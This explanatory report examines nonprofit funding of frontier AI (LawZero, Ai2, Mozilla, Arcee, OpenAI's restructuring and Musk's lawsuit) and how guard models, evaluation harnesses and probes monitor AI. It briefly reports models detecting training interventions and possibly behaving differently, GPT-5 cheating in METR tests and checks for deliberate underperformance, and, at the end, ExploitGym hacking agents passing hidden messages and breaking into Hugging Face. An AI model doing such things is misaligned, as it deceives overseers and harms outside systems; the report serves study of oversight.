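In 2025, LawZero planned to start from existing open models and then train at a larger scale. The 2026 paper rules out starting the full Predictor from an ordinary pretrained language model, because the safety argument depends on training only with sorted data. Researchers could still train an existing model further with LawZero's method and compare it with the original. This would test, with relatively little compute, whether the method makes a model more honest or better at reasoning.

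LawZero's first product will probably be more modest than the full design. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and that its immediate aim was a guardrail that could be attached to existing models. Catherine Saine, its vice-president of development and operations, also imagined working with companies such as Cohere to build LawZero's methods into their systems. "Maybe at the end we'll have a totally new model," she said. *How to keep AI in check?*, a Be Giant article that strongly supports LawZero, says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

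LawZero has published no results for a Scientist AI guardrail, including how many harmful actions it would catch or how many harmless ones it would block. The only experiments on LawZero's *Research* page in late November 2026 tested whether models can detect changes to their own internal activity, not whether the Predictor would work. Its researchers altered the internal activity of open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, including Ai2's Olmo, while the models read a particular sentence, then asked which sentence had been affected. All the models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. This matters for safety because developers use similar alterations in training, so a model might be able to notice that it is being trained and behave differently.

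The next stage needs much more computing power. In September, LawZero (2026) announced a dedicated computing centre in Canada, with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C, to pursue its research "at scale". LawZero expects Scientist AI to provide guardrails for today's frontier models, help scientists make discoveries, and improve understanding of AI's risks.

### Usefulness, agents and time

Useful AI systems run experiments, search databases and change their plans when something fails, so sceptics may doubt that a system which only predicts will ever compete with them. Bengio and his colleagues raise this objection and answer that the Scaffold can do these things under rules that people can read and audit, while the Predictor only estimates probabilities. They also argue that a good Predictor would keep the information an ordinary language model uses to write text, though they have not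 tested this with current training methods.

This objection is weaker against a guardrail, because customers would keep their existing agent and add the Predictor to it. They would worry about the cost instead. If the Predictor were as large as the agent and checked every action, it could roughly double the computing bill, and averaging over several explanations would increase the bill further.

The separation between predicting and acting is also easy to undo. Anyone who can ask the Predictor how likely an action is to achieve a goal can write a short program that queries it on each of a thousand actions and carries out the one most likely to succeed. The program and the Predictor together are an agent. LawZero accepts this and wants to build agents itself. Bengio hopes the Predictor can become a foundation for safe ones, and LawZero said in July that it was already researching them. The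 defence is that such an agent's goal would be written in code that people can inspect, and that the guardrail would still check each action.

That is an advantage over a goal hidden in a model's weights, but it protects people only if the operator wants to be safe. Someone with a copy of the Predictor could write a harmful goal and leave out the guardrail. LawZero therefore has a stronger reason than Ai2 to keep its best weights private, but doing so would make it harder for outsiders to check whether the Predictor is as honest as LawZero claims.

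Time may be the hardest problem, because the companies' agents already act in the real world, while LawZero still has to build its data pipeline and show that the Predictor works. LawZero could save time by training an existing open model further and selling it as a guardrail that might catch a useful share of harmful actions. But that model would already have learned to imitate people, so the theorem would not apply, and LawZero would have to show by ordinary testing that it was better than the guard models companies give away.

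## Whether a nonprofit can pay for frontier training

The C$300 million that Canada and Germany may give LawZero would pay 200 engineers C$300,000 each per year for five years. Whether it could also pay for a frontier model depends on which costs one counts. Some people count only the final training run, some add the experiments and staff behind it, and others count the data centres.

### What a frontier model costs

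In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4's final training run, the one that produced the model people use, cost about $40 million in chips and energy. The estimate included only the share of the chips' working life that the run used up, because their owner could use them again. Epoch AI also found that the cost of the largest runs had multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016. If that trend had continued from GPT-4's release in March 2023, a leading run in late 2026 would cost about $1 billion. This figure extends an old trend and is not an estimate for Claude Fable 5.2 or any other 2026 model, so it could be several times too high or too low.

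Before the final run, developers train many smaller models to choose the data, architecture and settings. According to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), this exploratory work takes 82% of a training effort in some cases. At that ratio, the final run is 18% of the total, so a $1 billion run would bring the total to about $5.6 billion. Epoch AI similarly estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with only a minority going to the final runs of released models.

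Staff are expensive too. A 2024 Epoch AI study estimated that pay for research staff, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing several leading models. A nonprofit has no shares to give, so it has to pay more in cash or find people who will work for less.

Data centres cost far more than any single model. Meta plans capital spending of up to $145 billion in 2026. Anthropic buys computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments at roughly $800 billion.

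Anthropic published its finances on 26 October, when it filed to sell shares to the public. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. That figure covers both training models and running them for customers, so it doesn't show the cost of training one model. Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the same period is a worse guide to training costs, because $72.4 billion of it came from revaluing convertible notes (loans that investors can swap for shares) and similar instruments as the company became more valuable.

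The accounts show that Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025 and earned $1.16 billion in revenue. A year later its revenue was $16.3 billion, well above its computing bill. A nonprofit could also charge customers, but it would first have to get through a period when computing alone cost twice what it earned.

By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so it has spent only about $10 billion more than it has earned. That is a fairer measure of what a nonprofit would need to follow the same path than the much larger headline figures. The nonprofit would still have to persuade suppliers to sign very large contracts based on revenue it did not yet have.

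### What nonprofits have to spend

Mozilla is one of the richest nonprofits in the field. It has over $1.4 billion in reserves and no debt, and it planned to spend about $650 million in 2026 (Shivam, 2026, *Mozilla bets $1.4 bn to tip balance of AI*). About 80% of that was for existing products, such as Firefox and the email program Thunderbird. The remaining $130 million was for open-source AI, including grants, fellowships and investments in start-ups.

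Mozilla could pay for one $1 billion training run by emptying its reserves, but it couldn't also pay for the experiments behind that run or for the next model. Mark Surman, the Mozilla Foundation's president, has said that Mozilla doesn't aim to outspend the big companies. It would rather look for weak points in the market and support smaller teams.

Ai2's largest grant funds Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), a project to build open models for researchers. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million over five years, and part of the money supports teams at four universities, according to NSF.

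| Organisation | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | About $1.4 billion | Reserves at the start of 2026 | All of Mozilla's work |
| Mozilla | About $130 million | 2026 | Open-source AI |
| Ai2 | $152 million | Five years | The OMAI project |
| LawZero | Up to C$300 million | Announced in September 2026 | Developing its new kind of AI |
| Anthropic | $8.95 billion | First half of 2026 | Computing for training and for customers |
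| Meta | Up to $145 billion | 2026 | All capital spending |

OMAI's $152 million comes to about $30 million a year. Meta's planned annual capital spending is roughly 4,800 times that.

The comparison exaggerates the disadvantage because capital spending buys buildings and chips that last for years, and Meta also uses them to run its social networks and choose advertisements. Anthropic's computing bill is a better comparison, at about 590 times OMAI's budget for the same six months, though it also includes the cost of serving customers.

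### How OpenAI turned to investors

OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in commitments, but by OpenAI's account the nonprofit received less than $45 million from Elon Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. In early 2017, its leaders concluded that building AGI would take billions of dollars of computing a year, more than any of them expected to raise in donations.

OpenAI published some of the founders' emails in 2024, after Musk first sued. The founders had discussed forming a for-profit company in the summer and autumn of 2017. OpenAI says that Musk wanted majority ownership, initial control of the board, and to be chief executive. In September, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of the other founders, objected that this could give him absolute control over AGI. Musk replied that they could either do something on their own or keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and that he would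 stop funding OpenAI until they had committed to stay.

In February 2018, Musk endorsed a proposal to attach OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, and pay for the research out of Tesla's income. The others declined, and he left the board that month. In December he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that OpenAI needed billions a year immediately.

OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and its leaders had an interest in showing that they had no alternative. But Musk, who had no such interest, agreed with them about the money needed.

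In March 2019, OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had invested, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion four months later and much more in the following years.

The cap became an obstacle as OpenAI tried to raise larger sums. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning the company into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it decided to keep the nonprofit in control. It completed a restructuring in October 2025 that removed the cap and gave investors ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26% of the company and the right to appoint its directors. Microsoft got about 27%, and employees and other investors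 held the rest.

This history is good evidence that the donations OpenAI could attract would not have kept it at the frontier, but weaker evidence that OpenAI needed every later change. OpenAI trained GPT-3 and GPT-4 under the capped-profit structure, so investors were willing to pay for frontier training even when their returns were capped. Removing the cap made it easier to compete for much larger sums and also made some shareholders richer.

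### Musk's lawsuit

Musk argues that OpenAI took his money for a charity and used it to build a business. He filed his current suit in federal court in 2024 and asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to block the conversion while the case continued. According to Fortune (2025), his lawyer put his contribution at about $45 million, and the judge questioned why he had given so much without a written contract. The lawyer replied that Musk's relationship with Sam Altman was "built on trust".

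In March 2025, the judge refused Musk's request to block OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. She found the founders' early emails "highly suggestive" but not enough by themselves, and called it a "toss-up" whether the donations had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She noted evidence that Musk had considered making OpenAI a for-profit company.

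In January 2026, the judge sent Musk's charitable-trust claim against OpenAI to trial. Musk argued that he had donated on the conditions that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*). OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that the donations came without conditions and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026).

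After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took about two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day, 18 May, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), which puts Musk's investment at $38 million. The jurors never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promise because, under the verdict form, they had to skip that question if they found the claim too old (Mondaq, *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, 2026).

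Musk said he would appeal. On 19 May, he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the charity claims so that he could appeal before the rest of the case ended. By October, she had not entered one and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq.

The remaining claims are mainly about competition. Musk and his company xAI say that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals by making exclusive deals for technology and computing and discouraging OpenAI's investors from backing competitors. The judge has doubts about these claims because she sees "fierce competition" in AI, but she asked for fuller arguments instead of dismissing them. OpenAI has brought its own unfair competition claims against Musk. On 1 July, the judge appointed R. David Proctor, a federal judge from Alabama, to mediate (MLex (2026)).

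Another lawsuit by Musk's companies, about ChatGPT's place on Apple's iPhones, goes to trial in Texas on 15 March 2027. Apple settled in September, leaving OpenAI as the only defendant, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026).

Another nonprofit following OpenAI's path therefore couldn't rely on this verdict. A donor who sued in time and had a written condition on the gift might do better than Musk did. A nonprofit that expects to need investors should probably tell its donors before taking their money.

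### Ai2 after its leaders left

Ai2 remained a nonprofit, and in 2026 it lost many of the people who had trained its models. On 12 March, it announced that Ali Farhadi was leaving after more than two and a half years as chief executive. Bill Hilf, the board chair, told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models, for which companies were spending billions of dollars a year on computing.

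When the interviewer asked why Farhadi couldn't do this at Ai2, Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit." The board had to consider whether trying to keep pace was the best use of donors' money. But Hilf also said that Ai2 would keep working on Olmo, that every programme planned for 2026 was fully funded, and that Farhadi's departure did not affect OMAI.

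Later that month, Microsoft hired Farhadi for the team it hopes will build "superintelligence". It also hired Ai2's chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, and two research leaders, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna. GeekWire reported that by May at least ten people had moved from Ai2 to Microsoft, including the core of the Olmo team. Ai2 described the moves as "a small number of departures".

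OMAI had already secured its chips by then, so a grant for computing was evidently not enough to keep the team together. Microsoft could offer far more computing, and probably higher pay. The people who left had shown they could train good models on a small budget, which also made them valuable to a company.

Ai2's funding may have been another reason. Its main donor is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created on Paul Allen's instructions. Unnamed sources told GeekWire that the fund was replacing its overall annual grant to Ai2 with funding based on proposals. They expected future support to favour practical applications over open foundation models. The fund replied that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that it was still developing its wider strategy.

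Some later accounts were less careful. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* repeated the report about the fund without mentioning that the sources were anonymous or that the fund had replied. It also described Hajishirzi as the leader of OMAI, but Noah Smith leads it and stayed at Ai2 to do so. Neither Hilf nor Ai2 said that Ai2 was giving up on foundation models, though a reader could easily conclude that it was. Hilf was talking about extreme scale, and Peter Clark, the interim chief executive, said in a May interview on Ai2's own site that open models "remain fundamental to what we do".

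The fund's size does support Hilf's point about scale. Even if the fund gave Ai2 its entire $3.1 billion, that would be less than the $5.6 billion projected above for one frontier model and its experiments.

Ai2 has continued to train models. In March it released Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter language model that in some cases needed about half as much training data as earlier ones. In May it switched on OMAI's new computing cluster, and Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, returned to lead Olmo research. Most of the models that followed were for particular tasks. Ai2's *Newsletter archive* lists MolmoAct 2, a model for robots, in June and MolmoMotion, which predicts where objects will move, in July. In October Ai2 released AstaBrief, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes scientific reports with citations, and in November it released the small Olmicro models.

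None of these language models is as large as Olmo 3. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that Ai2 had a "slim chance" to train a model of that size, and that he never got another big post-training project started. The nine newest posts on Ai2's *Latest research* page in late November were mostly about benchmarks and applications.

That looks like a move towards smaller and more specialised models, roughly as GeekWire's sources predicted. Ai2 may still train a larger one. In October it released Olmo-core 3, software for training large mixture-of-experts models, which have many parameters but use only some of them for each token. Ai2 would have little reason to build this software if it had given up on large models. Beltagy said in May that his team also planned "scaled pretraining".

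### Arcee's 33-day run

Arcee AI, a San Francisco start-up with about 30 employees, provides the best evidence that large models don't have to cost billions of dollars. Its first model had 4.5 billion parameters. In late 2025, it bet much of its remaining cash on Trinity Large, a far larger open-weight model with a budget of roughly $20 million. Pretraining took 33 days on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint.

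That is about 1.6 million chip-hours, or 75 times what Ai2 used for its largest Olmicro model. Yet the budget was smaller than OMAI's for one year and about a sixth of what Mozilla planned to spend on open-source AI in 2026. Several nonprofits could afford to train a model like this.

A nonprofit that spent what Arcee spent on Trinity Large would not get a frontier model. Trinity Large is much smaller than the leading models and trails Anthropic's and OpenAI's on many tests. Mark McQuade, Arcee's founder, said the company trained it mainly to prove that it could with so little. Arcee had raised only $50 million in total, so if the run had failed, it might not have had enough left for another. A charity's board might reject that risk.

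Investors were reluctant to support Arcee. Many doubted that a company could earn much from a model that anyone can download for free. Joe Floyd, one of Arcee's backers, said others refused because they had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic and did not want a cheap competitor to succeed.

This reluctance strengthens the case for charitable funding. A donor adds little by paying for something that investors would have financed anyway, but a good open model may have no other source of funds. The US Department of Energy seems to have seen a similar opportunity, and in July it partnered with Arcee to build a model for scientific research.

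### How far behind a nonprofit can afford to be

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A nonprofit might reasonably decide that a model four months behind is good enough for most purposes, and much cheaper.

The gap looks larger on Artificial Analysis' October index, where the best open-weight models scored little more than half as high as the leader. When the leaders are improving quickly, a model only a few months behind can score much lower, and the two groups measuring the gap also use different tests. The teams four months behind are mostly well-funded companies, many of them Chinese, so their results don't show that a nonprofit could stay as close.

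Training might cost less the further a developer is behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimated that for language models up to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If that rate still holds, a developer t months behind needs roughly 2^(−t/8) of the computing the leader used to reach the same level. That is 71% after four months, 35% after a year and 13% after two years.

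A follower can also skip experiments, because it already knows which ideas worked. If it had to repeat only a quarter of the $4.6 billion of experiments behind the projected $1 billion final run, it would spend about $1.5 billion to be four months behind, $760 million to be a year behind, and $270 million to be two years behind.

These figures rest on old trends and a guess about experiments, and they leave out the falling price of chips. Even so, staying four months behind the frontier appears to be expensive. LawZero or Mozilla might have enough money to train one model that is one or two years behind, but probably not to keep training models at that distance.

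Most of a follower's savings come from the leaders' spending. Followers can see from the leaders' finished models which approaches work, and they can copy any methods the leaders publish. They can also train on the answers of stronger models, or start from weights someone else has released, as Ai2 did when it post-trained Meta's Llama 3. In the calculation above, a follower that had to repeat all the experiments would pay about $3.9 billion instead of $1.5 billion to be four months behind.

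This dependence would do little harm if the leaders stopped spending, because the frontier would stop moving and followers could catch up. Followers would suffer more if the leaders kept spending but shared less, as Lambert already sees happening in post-training. A company can also stop releasing weights, or forbid customers to train rival models on its models' answers.

Ai2 argues that openness lets the next group avoid repeating expensive work. If nonprofits published their failed experiments along with their successes, they could share the 82%. This would make each model cheaper, though it would help companies and careless developers just as much.

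### Public money and donated chips

Governments could pay for a frontier model. No charity could come close to affording the European laboratory that the Centre for Future Generations has proposed, but the EU's members could fund it together. They have offered much less so far. Seven states are considering giving their EFAI laboratory 100 million processor-hours a year, which would be enough for about sixty pretraining runs the size of Arcee's if the chips were equally good. That would support a serious research programme and several large models behind the frontier.

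Public grants usually provide a fixed sum for several years, while frontier training costs rise. If those costs kept growing 2.4 times a year, the share of a frontier run that OMAI's $30 million could buy would shrink by a factor of about 33 in four years. To keep a nonprofit at the frontier, a government would have to more than double its contribution every year, which no legislature is likely to promise.

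Donated chips avoid part of the problem because the supplier bears the rising cost of new equipment. Nvidia says its contribution to OMAI includes B300 machines and the software to run them. But the supplier decides how long to keep giving. Lambert, in *Interconnects*, argues that Nvidia supports open models because it does not want to depend on a few large customers who could design their own chips. On 14 November, he called the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a major setback for open models in America. Nvidia still has the same commercial reason to support them, but Huang was one of their strongest supporters, and his successor must decide whether to pay for the next cluster.

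## How much safety tools can do without control of the model

A nonprofit that can't afford to train a frontier model can still build safety tools for other organizations' models. How much those tools achieve depends on their accuracy and on how much of each model its developer lets outsiders examine or change.

### How a guard model works

Many guard models are trained to match the labels people gave to thousands of messages, marking each as safe or unsafe under some policy. The policy itself is not given to the guard, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, so a new policy means training it again. Other guards check messages against a fixed list. Meta's list has 14 hazard categories, according to Mozilla's documentation page *Llama Guard*, and such a general list is unlikely to include the clinic's rule that only a nurse may tell a patient what dose to take.

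The open guard model gpt-oss-safeguard, which ROOST helped OpenAI test and document, takes a written policy and the chatbot's reply as input, then writes out its reasoning and ends with a verdict. The clinic's policy might read, "Flag any reply that states a dose. Do not flag a reply that only refers the patient to the leaflet." If the guard wrongly flags a reply about opening hours ("two to four on Tuesdays"), the contractor can read the reasoning, find the ambiguity and reword the policy the same afternoon. The method also works on an AI agent's actions if the contractor's software describes each proposed action in text and waits for the verdict before carrying it out.

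The larger of the two versions has 117 billion parameters and fits on one Nvidia H100 chip, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that it scored 46.3% on a test that gave it several policies at once. An item counted only if the guard got every policy right, so the score understates its accuracy on individual policies. A guard that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would score about 47%, if its errors were independent. OpenAI also warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that the guard's written reasoning sometimes departs from the policy.

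Guards are tedious to compare because they take different inputs and give their verdicts in different forms. Mozilla.ai, one of Mozilla's companies, wrote any-guardrail to handle these differences. *Introducing any-guardrail* shows that a developer can try another guard by changing a name in the code. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the software inserts the policy, prompts the model for a one-word verdict at the end, and searches the output for it. If it finds no verdict, it treats the message as a violation, according to Mozilla.ai's page on *gpt-oss-safeguard*. This default is sensible for checking a chatbot's reply about medicines, but it is bad for checking a patient's call for help, which it could wrongly flag.

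### Why most alarms can be false

Harmful actions are usually rare, so even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose AI agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch 95 harmful actions, miss five, and flag 9,999 harmless ones, so under 1% of its 10,094 alarms would be real.

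If p is the share of actions that are harmful, r the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the share of harmless actions that it flags, then

share of alarms that are real = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

A higher catch rate barely increases the share of alarms that are real. Even a monitor that caught all 100 harmful actions would still raise 9,999 false alarms, so under 1% of its alarms would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate, f, to 0.1% would raise that share to about 9%. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag only one in about 10,500 harmless actions.

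Reviewing every alarm at three minutes each would take about 505 hours, or more than five hours for each harmful action found. Reviewers would see about a hundred false alarms for every real one and might start to dismiss alarms without reading them. The operator could avoid this work by automatically blocking every flagged action, but that would stop 9,999 legitimate actions to prevent 95 harmful ones. This may be worthwhile if the harm is a leaked patient database, but not if it is a rude email.

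A second check reduces the problem. Suppose a slower, more careful guard reads only the 10,094 flagged actions, confirms 95% of the real alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones. About 90 real alarms and 100 false ones remain, which one person could review in a day or two. But the second guard would miss another five harms. The calculation also assumes that it doesn't repeat the first guard's mistakes, and two guards with similar training probably would share some.

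OpenAI uses this arrangement for biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers pick out the messages on these subjects, and Safety Reasoner, the internal reasoning model on which gpt-oss-safeguard is based, then reviews them. In some launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of OpenAI's total computing. A nonprofit that offered a similar service to millions of users would need a lot of computing even if it trained no frontier model.

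If the clinic gets 500 messages a day, the same monitor will raise about five false alarms a day, few enough for a nurse to read.

### How well guard models perform

Test sets usually contain a much higher share of harmful items than real use does, which makes guards look better than they would in practice. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, from Artificial Analysis, compared guards on 7,232 prompts from three public sets. About 7% of the prompts in one set, ToxicChat, are toxic, while 200 of the 450 prompts in another, XSTest, are unsafe. If the monitor in the example above were run on XSTest's mix of safe and unsafe prompts, 99% of its alarms would be real.

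The usual headline score, F1, has the same weakness. It is the harmonic mean of the share of harmful items the guard catches and the share of its alarms that are real. With the same catch and false-alarm rates, the example monitor would have an F1 of 0.97 on XSTest's mix but 0.02 on the million actions. A buyer should therefore look at the catch and false-alarm rates separately, as Artificial Analysis does. It found no best guard overall, because some caught more harm and others raised fewer false alarms. It made the comparison in partnership with Nvidia, which makes several of the guards, but says it did the analysis independently.

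False-alarm rates vary widely, even for one guard. When Mozilla.ai tested gpt-oss-safeguard on two sets of harmless prompts that look dangerous, the guard wrongly flagged 10% of one and 44% of the other. Its F1 scores on four sets of harmful and harmless text ranged from 0.78 to 0.92. *Exstill* (2026), a paper by the makers of a competing guard, reports results on 72,229 items from 21 public benchmarks in six languages. Gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard reportedly flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of the harmless items, and the makers' own guard flagged 9.8%.

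Many of the harmless items in such tests were chosen because they are confusing, so the false-alarm rates for ordinary messages should be lower. But even a 10% rate would produce almost 100,000 false alarms in the million actions.

*GuardSet-X* (2025), which tests guards against the policies of particular fields, found instead that guards let harmful content through more often than they flagged harmless content. Both results can be true, because a guard can be too sensitive to alarming words and still miss content that breaks a specialised rule without using such words. Determined users can also defeat filters, so a guard gives less protection against these users than its score on ordinary prompts suggests.

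*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) tested five commercial monitoring systems on eleven categories of harm and found none good enough for high-stakes use. Capable general models with a very simple prompt consistently detected misuse better than these specialised products. The paper recommends building monitors on strong frontier models. A nonprofit that did this would depend on the companies whose models it wanted to check.

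Other evidence is more favorable to small guards. In OpenAI's test with several policies, both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard narrowly beat GPT-5, a far stronger general model at the time. But OpenAI was testing its own guards, and guard makers also ran several of the other comparisons with their own products included. An exception is *BELLS-O* (2026), a study of the practical trade-offs between monitoring systems. The French nonprofit CeSIA collaborated on it, the UK's AI Security Institute gave it a grant, and its researchers declared no competing interests. Independent testing of guards is useful work for a nonprofit with nothing to sell, and it costs little compared with training a model.

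### Results in other languages

Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, tested 15 models in ten African languages. They began with questions that African physicians, teachers, lawyers and other experts had written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules for each question, and two other models wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. The team then translated everything with Google Translate and discarded poor translations. These are some of the F1 scores, out of 100:

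| Model | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard, 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 (general model) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

Anyone who looked only at the English scores would have overestimated how well these guards work in other languages. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard also did much worse than the smaller one when the policy was in an African language, so a buyer can't assume that the larger guard is the safer choice. Some of the drop may come from errors in the translated policies. Llama Guard scored low partly because the test used custom policies, and it was built to apply fixed categories.

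Guards can also raise more false alarms outside English. *Bielik Guard* (2026), from the makers of a Polish guard, reports that multilingual guards wrongly flagged 16% to 17% of Polish prompts. However, the makers couldn't directly compare how much harm each guard caught, and a guard that never flags anything has no false alarms. For this reason, *BabelSafe* (2026), which compares its makers' own guard with eleven multilingual ones, highlights a low false-alarm rate only when the guard catches at least half the harmful items.

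In Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Roya Pakzad and Daniel Nissani tested whether the language of a policy alone could change a guardrail's verdict. They wrote 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials who interview them might ask, and translated them into Farsi. Three chatbots answered all 60 versions. Three guardrails then judged each answer against an English policy and a Farsi policy with the same meaning. One guardrail, Glider, gave scores that differed between the two policies by at least two points on a five-point scale in 36% to 53% of cases, depending on the chatbot. Another, FlowJudge, did so in at most 3.3% of cases, but it was lenient with nearly every answer, so its consistency may not mean much.

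The guards' explanations were sometimes wrong too. Glider faulted one answer for misusing names that did not appear in it. Guards also described legal deadlines as accurate with no way to look them up. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* reports that Mozilla.ai has since begun testing whether search and other tools make guards more reliable.

The experiment was small, and one of its authors made all the human judgements, but it includes a good example of what an outside group can contribute. Advising a political refugee to contact his country's embassy looks harmless under a general safety policy, but it could expose him to arrest or deportation. Someone who works with refugees would know to write a rule against this advice, and could do so without access to the model's weights.

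### How an evaluation harness works

A guard checks one message at a time, while an evaluation harness measures how a model behaves over many tests. For a multiple-choice question, EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness doesn't need the model to write anything. It gives the model the question followed by each possible answer in turn, and adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens:

score(answer) = Σ log P(token | question and earlier tokens)

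The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Long answers have more tokens and tend to score lower, so the harness can also divide each score by the answer's length.

Companies that sell access to closed models often don't disclose these probabilities. A tester then has to ask for a written answer and search it for the chosen letter, which can give the same model a different score. So even this simple test depends a little on what the company permits.

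Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, suits longer tasks. Each test has a dataset of problems, a solver that sets out the prompts and tools the model uses on each problem, and a scorer that checks the result. The model can work as an agent, running commands in a sealed-off computer called a sandbox. Inspect logs each step, so a researcher can check whether an agent failed because it lacked the skill or because the sandbox was missing a program.

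Evaluations often use another model to score open-ended answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that these model judges were a promising baseline but needed human oversight, especially for subtle harms. It also found that models' own safeguards were slightly weaker outside English.

A harness can show that a model does something, but it needs many tests to show that the model rarely does it. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that harmful actions occur less often than one time in 10,000, the rate in the earlier example, a tester would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. The result would apply only to situations like those in the tests, and only if the model behaved the same way when nobody was testing it.

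Fixed tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI planned to stop publishing an older test of whether its models refuse forbidden requests, because recent models scored almost perfectly, and replaced it with a harder one. Somebody has to keep writing new tests, and a nonprofit can do this without the developer's permission.

### How interpretability tools read a model

Interpretability tools use the numbers inside a model while it works, so they need white-box access. One of the simplest is a linear probe. Each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which researchers write as a vector h. A researcher might run the model on 1,000 requests for help with fraud and 1,000 ordinary questions about banking, and record h each time. She then fits a vector of weights w and a constant b so that

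σ(w · h + b)

is close to 1 for the requests about fraud and close to 0 for the others. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The probe reuses work the model has already done, so checking a new request costs almost nothing, whereas a guard model has to read the whole text again.

The probe might have learned to detect something else the fraud requests share, such as an urgent tone. She can check this by testing the probe on urgent but honest requests. She can also change the activations in the direction of w and see whether the model's answer changes as she expects. This second experiment requires control of the running model as well as a record of its activity.

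An outside group can develop a probe on an open-weight model, but the probe's weights, w, work only on that model. To use the method on a closed model, its developer would have to collect new activations, refit the probe and run it on its own servers. Performance was also uneven in the study that planted behaviours in OLMo 2 and Gemma, and a method that finds planted faults may not find natural ones.

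### What deeper access adds

Each kind of access allows different checks.

| Access | What outsiders can do | What they still can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Run tests and count failures | Why the model failed |
| Written reasoning | Look for cheating or deliberate underperformance | Whether the text reflects what the model actually computed |
| Weights | Fit probes, alter internal activity, train the model further | Which data or rewards caused a behaviour |
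| Training data and records | Trace a behaviour to its source | How the company used the finished model |
| Staff and internal logs | Reconstruct what happened inside the company | Whatever the company withholds |

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 before its release in 2025 shows how testers benefit from seeing a model's reasoning as well as its answers. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of that reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading.

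A company can also grant one kind of access without the others. In its most detailed investigation so far, METR had access to logs and reasoning and could talk with staff, but it did not have access to the model.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a piece of software and a specific vulnerability, which the agent must use to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but many of them left messages for one another in a shared software store. Some then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open AI software.

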